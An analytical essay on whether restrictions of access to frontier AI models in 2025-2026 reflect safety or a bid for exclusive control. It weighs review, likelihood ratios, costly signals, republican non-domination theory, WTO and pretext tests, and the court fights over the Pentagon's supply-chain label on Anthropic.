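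### Secrecy, speed, expertise and capture

Detailed evidence about a dangerous model can help attackers, so a review can't be fully public. British courts face a similar problem in some national security cases, where a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the person who isn't allowed to see it. The advocate usually can't discuss the evidence with that person afterwards. Even with that limitation, using special advocates in AI access reviews would be better than the present situation, in which a refused applicant has nobody who can look at the evidence.

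Speed is a harder problem. A review as thorough as METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic would have finished long after the GPT-5.6 preview and the Fable order had ended. A reviewer can work faster by asking a narrow question, such as whether other public models can do the same thing. The reviewer can also leave the restriction in place during the review, which makes a mistake less dangerous but gives whoever imposed the restriction a reason to delay the review.

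The reviewer can take some risks with hosted models because the developer can cut off a user at any time. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the reviewer could order a closely monitored trial, which would not be possible with published weights.

Few people outside the frontier companies know how to test these models, and many of them used to work at those companies. Still, AISI, METR and several security firms already do this kind of testing. It may be harder to find people who can weigh the harm of a restriction, since an expert on jailbreaks doesn't necessarily know what a hospital loses without the model. The reviewing body would need members from institutions like hospitals as well as technical staff.

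The risk that a reviewer will be captured depends largely on who pays it. Anthropic's October bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't affect the evaluators' independence. Truthout calls this payment arrangement a conflict of interest. It would be safer for all frontier developers to pay a fee into a common fund and for someone else to assign the reviewers. Governments can capture a reviewer too. CAISI could do the technical tests in a case like Fable's, but it shouldn't rule on an order from its own department.

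A reviewer may also favour restrictions without outside pressure, because it would be blamed if it granted access and the user caused a disaster. A needless refusal is less likely to draw blame, since the harm is spread among people who never got the tool, and few of them will know about it. Publishing how often the reviewer overturns refusals would at least make it easier to notice if it had begun upholding them automatically.

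The accord's signatories could try a modest version of this without waiting for Congress. When they set their minimum standards for internal controls, they could also have their auditors check whether a sample of refusals matched the company's stated reasons. The auditors couldn't overrule anyone, and the companies would still pay them. But a company that restricts access only for safety would have little to lose from the extra check.

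## What the cases show when safe practice also narrows access

No outside auditor is known to have checked a developer's refusals, so the public has to judge most restrictions by their terms. The table applies the five features to thirteen restrictions from 2025 and 2026. A restriction counts as independently reviewed only if an outsider examined the decision to restrict access, so tests of the model alone don't count. "Unknown" means outsiders lack the information to judge.

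| Restriction | Published criteria | Proportionality | Independent review | Equal treatment | Sunset term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Not met | Unknown | Not met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Mythos models, October 2026 | Met | Met | Partly met | Unknown | Not met |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Partly met | Met | Not met | Unknown | Not met |
| Fable 5's limit on AI development | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
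| Windsurf cut-off | Not met | Unknown | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| OpenAI cut-off | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Cursor cut-off | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Unknown | Not met |
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Met | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Not met |
| Governments' access to Mythos | Not met | Unknown | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
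| GPT-5.6 preview | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Unknown | Partly met |
| US preview under the June order | Partly met | Met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met |
| China's draft export licences | Met | Partly met | Not met | Unknown | Not met |

Some of these marks are close calls. For example, Anthropic said in April that a wider release depended on better safeguards, and a stricter judge might not count such a vague condition as a sunset term.

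The cases agree most on independent review, a criterion that no restriction fully meets. Only Anthropic's October rules come near it, because the US government helps review applications for the top tier, but the government also uses the models. No restriction fully meets the criteria for equal treatment or sunset terms either.

The cases differ more on criteria and proportionality. Two of the three restrictions with clear criteria rely on a number that is easy to check but only loosely related to danger: 50% of a company's shares, or 2 trillion parameters. Whoever restricts access may have to choose between a rule that outsiders can predict and one that fits the risk. Haste also seems to matter. The government issued the export order about a day after Amazon's warning, and it is the only restriction that fails on every feature. The programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI developed over months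 do better.

The Windsurf cut-off and governments' access to Mythos have the same marks on all five features. Anthropic openly cut off Windsurf for commercial reasons, whereas security probably explains at least part of the governments' wait. This suggests that the five features don't separate commercial reasons from security ones well.

### Why a careful developer would also narrow access

If each generation of models is more dangerous than the last, a developer that cares only about safety will give fewer people full access to each new model. Toh and Jain recommend this kind of narrowing, and would put each model in the strictest tier that any one of their measures indicates. A model that can work unsupervised for long periods, or start other agents, would move towards the strictest tier even if it had gained no other skill. A model whose safeguards nobody has yet shown to work would get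 the narrowest access its tier allows. A regulator with no interest in anyone's market share could therefore have imposed much of the narrowing seen in 2026.

The objection also applies to most of the failures in the table. When a danger is new, nobody has written a standard for it, and few people are qualified to review the evidence. Some of the evidence is too sensitive to publish, and nobody knows when the danger will pass. A sincere developer under these conditions could easily have a record as poor as the ones above.

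Narrowing access is therefore an unreliable sign that someone is seeking exclusive control, because it happens about as often for innocent reasons. In *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today*, Alberto discusses the GPT-5.6 preview and can't tell whether the US government was really afraid of the model or only pretending, because the public would be refused access either way.

If narrowing access is poor evidence that a developer wants exclusive control, it is also poor evidence that the developer takes safety seriously, even when the company cites its restrictions as proof.

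### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the updated odds.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers with dangerous models, 200 want exclusive control and 800 are sincere about safety. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

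1. **They narrow access.** Suppose 95% of the control-seekers do this and 90% of the sincere developers. That leaves 190 control-seekers and 720 sincere developers, so the share of control-seekers rises only to 21%. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06.
2. **They fail one feature**, such as published criteria. Suppose 60% of the remaining control-seekers fail it and 20% of the sincere developers, a ratio of 3. That leaves 114 control-seekers and 144 sincere developers, and the share rises to 44%.
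3. **They fail another feature**, with the same percentages. If the two failures are independent, about 68 control-seekers and 29 sincere developers remain, and the share is 70%.

If both failures are really one piece of evidence, the calculation should stop at 44%. Failures are independent here if, once you know a developer's motive, learning of one doesn't make another more likely. The failures of access restrictions often aren't independent. The Commerce Department's hurry in June could explain why the export order had no criteria, no outside review and no end date. Someone who gave each of the order's five failures a ratio of 3 and treated them as independent would go from 21% to 98%, largely by counting the effects of one day's hurry as separate evidence.

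The starting estimate of how likely a restriction is to be self-interested matters as much as the evidence. *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, an opinion article in Business Standard, claims that most past trade restrictions justified by security were really protectionist, though it adds that it may be too soon to assume this about AI. Someone who applied that claim to AI would start above 50%. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) draws on years of reporting on companies to conclude that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark "aren't faking it", so he would presumably start much lower when judging Anthropic.

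The same illustrative evidence leaves such readers far apart:

| Starting estimate | After narrowing | Two failures counted as one | Two independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 33% |
| 20% | 21% | 44% | 70% |
| 60% | 61% | 83% | 93% |

Two people can therefore agree about everything a developer did and still disagree about its motive. Better evidence would bring them closer, but they have no good count of past cases on which to base their initial estimates of how likely a safety motive is. The Hilti, AT&T and Celgene cases can't provide one, since they are on record only because somebody fought the restrictions. Companies that restricted a dangerous product and drew no complaint are much harder to find.

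### Which failures mean something

A missing feature is good evidence that a developer is seeking control only if sincere developers rarely leave it out, and its presence is reassuring only if a developer seeking control would find it hard to fake.

The many failures on independent review do little to distinguish sincere developers from control-seeking ones. No outside body has the job of reviewing refusals to grant access, so both kinds of developer fail almost equally often. A failure would be stronger evidence of control-seeking if a suitable reviewer existed and the developer turned it away.

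A developer can also imitate review fairly easily by choosing the reviewer or limiting what the reviewer sees. thezvi doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a company couldn't game if it wanted to. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion article, alleges that evaluators have ties to Anthropic. It claims that METR gets some of its money from a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If the Accenture figure is right, the firm has a lot to lose by upsetting its client. But METR has published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, which is better evidence of independence than a list of its funders. It makes sense to ask how often any reviewer has disagreed with the company it reviews.

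Honest developers often withhold their access criteria for the sake of secrecy. Secrecy can justify withholding the details of a test but not the general rule, so a developer that publishes neither looks worse. Published criteria are also easy to fake. A developer seeking exclusive control can publish a reasonable list and still reserve the right to refuse anyone, as many honest companies do. Faking is harder if the developer must also publish how many applicants it accepted and why it refused the others.

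Urgency is the usual excuse for a disproportionate restriction, but after a few weeks whoever imposed it should have found out which uses are dangerous. A developer that runs the only tests can fairly easily make a restriction look proportionate by exaggerating the danger. Even a narrow restriction can hurt the developer's rivals. Fable 5's limit on AI development affects few requests, but those requests are for work that might help a competitor catch up.

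A sincere developer may leave out a sunset term because the danger may not end by a set date. It has less excuse for not scheduling a review, since a review doesn't commit it to releasing anything. A developer seeking exclusive control can include a sunset term and still keep the restriction in place, either by renewing it each time or by choosing an end condition that only the developer can certify.

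Equal treatment is the most useful feature because a developer seeking control couldn't imitate it convincingly without giving up the advantage it wants. It could imitate it partially by admitting a rival for one harmless purpose and then pointing to the rival's name on the list. Google got Mythos Preview only to secure its software, so its inclusion is weaker evidence than general access would have been. A sincere developer can also have good reasons to treat applicants differently, such as poor security at one of them.

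Passing this test can be stronger evidence about a developer's motives than failing it. Suppose, again only for illustration, that half of sincere developers give rivals the same terms and 10% of control-seekers do. A failure then multiplies the odds of control-seeking by 1.8, because 90% of control-seekers fail and so do 50% of sincere developers, while a pass divides the odds by 5. An estimate of 44% would rise to 59% after a failure but fall to 14% after a pass. None of the thirteen restrictions clearly passes, so we don't yet have this stronger evidence.

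### Costly signals

A costly signal is an action that would be much more expensive for someone with the feared motive than for someone without it, so high expense alone doesn't make an action a costly signal. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters to protect its model weights and research secrets from theft. That work is presumably expensive and protects the public from thieves, but it also protects Anthropic's lead, so a company seeking exclusive control would be willing to pay for it too.

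Giving up revenue is a better signal. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi partly agrees, but adds that Anthropic doesn't always do the right thing, and that circumstances sometimes force it to do so.

Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next model shows how hard it is to measure such a sacrifice. According to Mathur, Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects when they could have worked on products. But Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay doesn't affect the models Anthropic already sells, and IANS's *Anthropic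 delays next AI model for safety work* reports that smaller research projects are continuing.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. They rose about 8% in early trading, according to the Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. A sacrifice that makes the company more valuable is weak evidence of a safety motive, because a company seeking exclusive control would make it too. But the share price is an imperfect measure of what Anthropic gave up, because investors already knew part of the story from its prospectus and may have been reacting to something else in Amodei's essay.

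Limits on a developer's own internal use should best distinguish safety motives from a desire for exclusive control, because a developer seeking exclusive control wants full use of its model for itself. Such a developer loses only sales by restricting customers, but it loses its advantage by restricting its own staff. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small signal of this kind. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them if they began to hurt the company.

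Outsiders also can't easily see whether a company is keeping such a promise. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares the problem to the test ban treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but allowed underground tests, which they couldn't detect. A data centre that is training the next model looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions, so a dishonest company could break its promise without being caught. Embedded evaluators could make this harder if they could read the logs of which model each research team used.

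**Accepting an outsider's veto** would be the strongest signal of the three if the veto covered internal use, because the company couldn't withdraw it when it became inconvenient. Amodei has proposed such a veto, but proposing one demands much less of a company than complying with one, particularly when Congress may never enact it.

Even a real veto might suit a large company, which can afford the tests more easily than a newcomer can. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation. Proposing a veto is therefore a stronger signal of a safety motive when the veto hurts the company more than it hurts smaller competitors. Anthropic could also send a signal without waiting for Congress, by signing a contract that lets an outside body overturn its refusals. No frontier developer is known to have done this.

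### What happens to a restriction over time

Once better safeguards or an equally capable competitor reduce the danger, a developer that restricted access for safety should widen it, while one seeking exclusive control would rather find a new reason to keep the restriction.

Suppose 70% of sincere developers widen access within six months of such a change, compared with 30% of control-seekers. An estimated 44% chance that a developer is seeking control would fall to 25% if access widened in that time and rise to 65% if it didn't. These figures are also illustrative, but this kind of evidence can plausibly change an estimate much more than the original decision to narrow access.

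GPT-2 fits the prediction for a sincere safety motive well, and Mythos fits it reasonably well, since the public got a filtered version after two months. But Anthropic didn't widen access immediately when GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview in April, so Anthropic's safeguards probably affected the timing more than its competitor did. OpenAI's record with Daybreak is mixed because it gave more organisations access to its strongest tools but stopped taking new applications from individuals. Anthropic's ownership rule has stayed in place for more than a year, although the companies it bars have capable alternatives.

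Why a restriction changed also matters. The White House restored Britain's early access after lobbying, and Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden limit visible after a public outcry. Changes made under pressure are weaker evidence of sincerity than changes the restrictor had promised in advance, but they count against exclusive control because they show that outsiders could still challenge the decision.

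The apparent end of a restriction can also be misleading if a similar one replaces it. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 July, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both public by then, so someone who looked only at those two models would have concluded that the government had stepped back.

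Developers can create the same impression without meaning to, because there is always a newer model to restrict. Five months after it first restricted Mythos Preview, Anthropic still described access to Mythos 5.1 as limited to a small set of vetted organisations. That could mean that the restriction never ends, or that each new model is dangerous enough to justify another one. A more informative test is whether the public can now get the level of help that was too dangerous to release in April.

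Estimates of how quickly open models catch up give a rough date for this test. Stimson Center cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models are 6 to 9 months behind the best closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites Mozilla's September estimate of just over four months. If those estimates hold for hacking, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview should appear between August 2026 and January 2027. Once one does, a developer that still withholds that level of help from defenders needs a new explanation. The same applies to Gemini 4 Argon, which Google withheld from the public "for now", according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

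### Mixed motives

The example with 1,000 developers assumes that each one is either sincere or seeking control. Real companies and governments usually have several motives. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the American companies calling for slower development have "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety" about cheaper Chinese models. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute fears that the companies will form a "safety cartel", but he thinks they sincerely hold many of their views. Even The American Conservative grants that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions.

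Conversely, power can become concentrated without anyone wanting it. Konwinski worries that AI is drifting that way because of the incentives of a few organisations. An employee's proposal to restrict access for safety reasons may pass easily because the sales department likes it too, while a proposal to share a model with a rival might be just as safe and never reach a decision.

When a company has mixed motives, it is useful to ask which parts of a restriction it would have imposed for safety alone. Safety can explain why Fable 5 refuses to help the public with hacking, but it explains less well why a careful AI developer can't apply for an exemption from the limit on AI development. The hacking restriction could therefore be sound while the limit on AI development needs a better defence, even though the same company imposed both on the same day.

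A developer with mixed motives would probably publish criteria and restrict only dangerous uses, since it gives up little by doing either. It would be slower to offer rivals equal terms or accept an end date, because these would reduce its lead. The table shows roughly this pattern. But a sincere developer would also find equal terms and end dates harder to offer, so the pattern is consistent with mixed motives but doesn't prove them.

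### The cost of being wrong

Outsiders who excuse a power grab may not get a chance to correct the mistake, because if internal use makes a developer's lead compound, each month of delay makes that lead harder to challenge. The Stimson Center thinks that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right and that Anthropic probably meant well, but warns that the precedent could help less friendly companies control access later. It adds that, whatever the motive, money and attention devoted to keeping models from attackers aren't available for repairing weak systems. It also notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the American cybersecurity agency CISA for 2027.

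The opposite mistake is to treat real caution as a power grab. A developer that gets the same criticism whether or not its restriction is justified has less reason to hold back the next dangerous model. It might also restrict access secretly, as Anthropic first did with Fable 5's limit on AI development, or publish a dangerous model's weights to prove its good faith. Willison, who had no access to Mythos Preview, still called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

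How sure one should be before acting depends on how the harm from excusing a power grab compares with the harm from a false alarm. In a simple model, acting makes sense once the probability of control-seeking exceeds the harm from a false alarm divided by the sum of both harms. If excusing a power grab is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 20%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%, and if a false alarm is four times as bad, it is 80%. With the illustrative estimate of 44%, one would act only in the first case.

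The threshold for acting also depends on the action. A sincere company needs only a little staff time to report how many applicants it refused, so even a small suspicion justifies asking. An outside review of a disputed refusal is more of a burden, but the restriction stays in place while the reviewer works. Forcing a developer to release a model could cause irreversible harm if the danger is real, and 44% would be far too low to justify that.

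## Whether motive matters

Some people would call it a distraction to look for a developer's motive. If one company alone decides who may use a powerful model, everyone else depends on its goodwill, however good its intentions are. The definitions of exclusive control and of what Stead and Hobbs call extreme concentration fit this view, since neither includes motive.

### Unfree under a kind master

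In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), the philosopher Philip Pettit starts from Isaiah Berlin's picture of freedom as a row of open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door whenever he likes. Even if he never does, people go through only because he lets them, so Pettit counts them as unfree. They lack what he calls non-domination, which means not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. The classic example of someone who lacks it is a slave with a kindly master, and a modern example is an employee whose company can fire them at will.

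A slave who learns to read his master's moods may suffer less, but he isn't any freer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* concludes that the aim should be to make the master "less of a master", not a better person. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this theory to AI, uses Pettit's word "antipower" for the power people need over those who govern their lives.

Suppose a hospital's security team has relied on a restricted model for years and received excellent service. If the team finds an embarrassing flaw in one of the developer's products, it has a reason to hesitate before publishing. No developer is known to have punished a user for this. But Pettit asks whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The team can't do that with the developer if nobody could stop the developer from cutting off its access.

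The same goes for a state. In 1769, Joseph Priestley wrote that a power able to take one penny from the lightly taxed American colonists could also take their last. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic lasted only 18 days, but Lutnick kept the power to impose it again.

Pettit's theory protects only choices that everybody can exercise at the same time. Unlimited help with hacking isn't one of them, so the theory doesn't require a developer to give everyone the model. Pettit objects to someone controlling access without being accountable to anybody. A central bank also has a lot of discretion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doesn't count that as domination as long as the bank is held to publicly known goals and limits.

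Philosophers disagree about how much control is enough. Some think reliable, well-known rules are enough. If so, an outsider who enforced Anthropic's published criteria might solve the problem. Others want the people affected to share control, which would probably require legislation. Pettit's test for a state is whether those who lose from a decision can attribute it to bad luck rather than to a hostile or indifferent will. The two-person firm in Nairobi could accept a refusal from OpenAI as bad luck if it got a reason and a chance to appeal.

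The argument is weakest when a developer has never offered the model. On Pettit's account, an offer adds an option to those a person already has, so a company that makes no offer arguably takes nothing away. The argument is stronger for people who already depend on a model, as Fable 5's users did in June, but less so if they can easily switch to another supplier. It is also stronger for people the model could be used against.

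### New owners, officials and purposes

A restriction can also outlast the good intentions behind it. A developer restricts a model by building identity checks, a list of approved users and a way to cut people off, and these work just as well for the company's next leaders, whatever their motives.

OpenAI reasoned this way when it planned to cut off Cursor because SpaceX had bought Cursor. A customer could be just as wary of OpenAI changing owners. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust offers some protection against new shareholders, but its trustees can change too.

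Officials can take control of access to a restricted model without buying the company that made it. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), he threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without those limits. He chose the label. If a government ever carried out the second threat with a model like Mythos, the developer's rules would still keep the public out while the government used the model as it pleased.

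The Pentagon's supporters also argued against unchecked power. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the attorney Joel Thayer objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". He has a point, since voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's board. However, Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, so Anthropic could refuse to help with an operation but couldn't veto it. Accepting Thayer's argument would also leave the military's power unchecked unless someone else could refuse.

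A restriction can take on a new purpose even if nobody acts in bad faith. Anthropic used classifiers to block help with hacking and biology, then used the same method to limit help with building AI. Lutnick applied a rule about military intelligence agencies to every foreigner.

A developer could guard against this with a clause like the one in Cursor's contract, which let OpenAI reconsider when Cursor changed owners. If the developer itself changed owners, or wanted to use a restriction for a new purpose, the restriction would lapse unless an outsider approved it again.

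### The case for asking about motive

Some critics of Pettit, including Robert Goodin, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think non-domination is just a more obscure name for being secure against interference. If they are right, motive matters a great deal, because a sincere developer is less likely to abuse its power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a person with a reliably kind master may be fairly secure but still has a master. But Pettit also thinks domination comes in degrees, depending partly on how congenial the powerful party finds it to intrude. The disagreement is therefore about whether a good motive can ever be enough to prevent domination.

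Motive also affects how much discretion to allow. A developer may discover a danger that no rule covers, and someone has to decide what to do before reviewers can meet. It makes sense to give more discretion to people who have used it honestly before. Parents need some unchecked power over their children, but children's rights have reduced that power without destroying family life. Similarly, a developer could keep the power to act in an emergency but not to extend the emergency on its own.

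Blame also depends on motive. A developer that honestly overestimated a danger should correct its mistake, while one that invented the danger deserves a penalty. The CREATES Act makes a similar distinction by requiring the extra payment mainly from brand-name drug makers that had no legitimate reason for the delay.

The best argument for considering motive is that ignoring it can punish careful developers for what they are able to do. Any company that finishes training a dangerous model has power over others, even if it trained the model to study the danger. If it publishes the weights, it no longer controls who has access, so judged by non-domination alone, it may look better than a company that withholds the model to protect hospitals from attack. Non-domination can't be the only standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that freedom from domination is one good among several,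 and safety from attack is another. An outside check doesn't have to be a punishment, but it still takes time and money from a company that may have done nothing wrong.

### Testing a measure by its design and effects

World Trade Organization (WTO) law mostly avoids the question of motive. Under Article XX of its main agreement on goods, a government may restrict trade for reasons such as protecting health. But it may not apply the restriction in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries where the same conditions prevail, or to "a disguised restriction on international trade" (NUS Centre for International Law, *WTO Unit 8 General Exceptions*, 2017). Judges first ask whether the restriction serves its stated aim and whether it is necessary for that aim or related to it, depending on the aim. They then look at how the government applies it.

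The legal scholar Bartels says the second step has decided a number of disputes. The advocacy group Public Citizen counts 12 cases in which a government's defence failed at this step. Another 17 failed because the measure wasn't necessary or related to its aim, and nine because the measure fell outside the permitted aims.

Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres because they wear out sooner than new ones, and piles of waste tyres breed mosquitoes that spread disease. But it exempted its neighbours in the Mercosur trade bloc, whose tyres become waste just as quickly. In 2007, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban could be necessary for health but ruled against Brazil because the exemption had nothing to do with health. Brazil had introduced the exemption after losing a case before a Mercosur tribunal, so it may well have had no wish to protect its own industry.

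Applied to AI, such a test would catch unexplained differences in treatment. An official who gave a model to Japan's government but not to Britain's would have to name a difference in risk, and "because they're American companies" wouldn't qualify. The test doesn't depend on evidence of private motives, such as leaked emails. However, an honest government can fail it, as Brazil perhaps did, and a restriction that is well designed today can pass even if its author plans to misuse it later.

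WTO rules bind governments, so they don't cover a developer's own choice of customers. A government that restricted a model would probably rely on the separate national security exception, which lacks the clause against discrimination and disguised restrictions.

### Testing the stated reason

American courts sometimes ask whether a government agency gave its real reason for a decision. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned a plan to ask every household about citizenship in the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. According to a passage quoted by Above the Law, the records showed that he had wanted the question since taking office and that his staff had looked for another agency to request it.

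The Court held that the law allowed Ross to ask the citizenship question, but sent the decision back because his explanation seemed "contrived". Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions" that courts and the public can examine (The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019)). An effects test could have missed this problem, because the question is lawful if an agency has an honest reason for it.

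The pretext test catches only some false reasons, though. LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019) quotes the Court contrasting Ross with the typical agency, which has both stated and unstated reasons. An official who really fears a model and also wants leverage over its developer would therefore probably pass, as would a liar who left no records. The remedy is also limited. SCOTUSblog noted that the government could try again with a better explanation, but it ran out of time and the census went ahead without the question.

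Justice Samuel Alito thought a court had "no authority to stick its nose into" whether Ross's stated reasons were his real ones, as quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*. His objection has some merit for AI, because a judge who suspects an official's motive might overturn a restriction on a model that really is dangerous.

### Two courts on the Pentagon's label

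Courts issued rulings of both kinds on the Pentagon's label within a month. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in California found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She compared what officials said with what they did. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential to national security. Afterwards, the Pentagon kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic, telling it "we are very close here". The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

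The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also held that Anthropic didn't meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk and that Hegseth had skipped required steps, so the government would have lost much of the case even if Judge Lin had never considered its motive.

In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label under a different law. That law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as doing so, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

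Some people fear that ignoring motive punishes careful actors. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk comes close to what they fear, because it means a supplier that openly limits its model can end up in the same legal category as a saboteur. When the court upheld the designation, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The Pentagon does have a practical argument, since a soldier whose software won't carry out an order has the same problem whatever the supplier's reason.

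### A sincere developer and a supervised one

A middle position is to judge a restriction by its effects and the checks on it, and to use motive only to predict whether whoever imposed it will relax it. Two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, can test this. Alder sincerely wants to reduce danger, but no outsider can overrule it. Birch wants to keep its model for itself, but a reviewer can read its records, order it to give an applicant access, and limit what its own staff do with the model.

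At first, most applicants would be better off with Alder. It admits the firm in Nairobi once it is satisfied that doing so is safe, and loosens its rules when the danger falls. Birch exaggerates the danger and admits the firm only when the reviewer orders it to, so the firm waits an extra month.

The comparison changes if control of Alder can pass to someone else. Suppose, for illustration, that Alder imposes no unjustified restrictions while its founders are in charge, but that each year there is a 10% chance that someone who wants exclusive control takes over permanently. The chance that this has happened is 19% after two years, 27% after three and 52% after seven. Suppose also that Birch's reviewer overturns 80% of its unjustified restrictions, so 20% survive. Birch is then safer from the third year on. If the reviewer overturns only half, Alder is safer until the seventh year.

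These numbers overstate the case for Alder, because a sincere company can also be wrong, and if it overestimates a danger, nobody can make it reconsider. They may also overstate the case for Birch, since a company that resents its reviewer will probably lobby to weaken it. If Birch persuades the government to exempt internal use from the review, it can admit every applicant the reviewer names and still keep its best models for its own researchers. Alder would then be the better choice, at least for the first few years.

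The middle position handles both companies fairly well, since Alder is still reviewed and a sound restriction can stand even if Birch imposed it. Motive still helps the reviewer decide where to focus. Birch's restrictions need frequent review and a default end date, while Alder might need a review only once a year and whenever its leadership changes.

Hardly any developer has a reviewer like Birch's. Someone who judged today's restrictions strictly by the checks on them would reject nearly all of them, including some that protect people. Until such reviewers exist, the public has to rely on motive more than it should, with little good evidence of what the motive is. A developer with a good record could reasonably get, say, six months to arrange an outside review, but that period should end early if the company's ownership changes.
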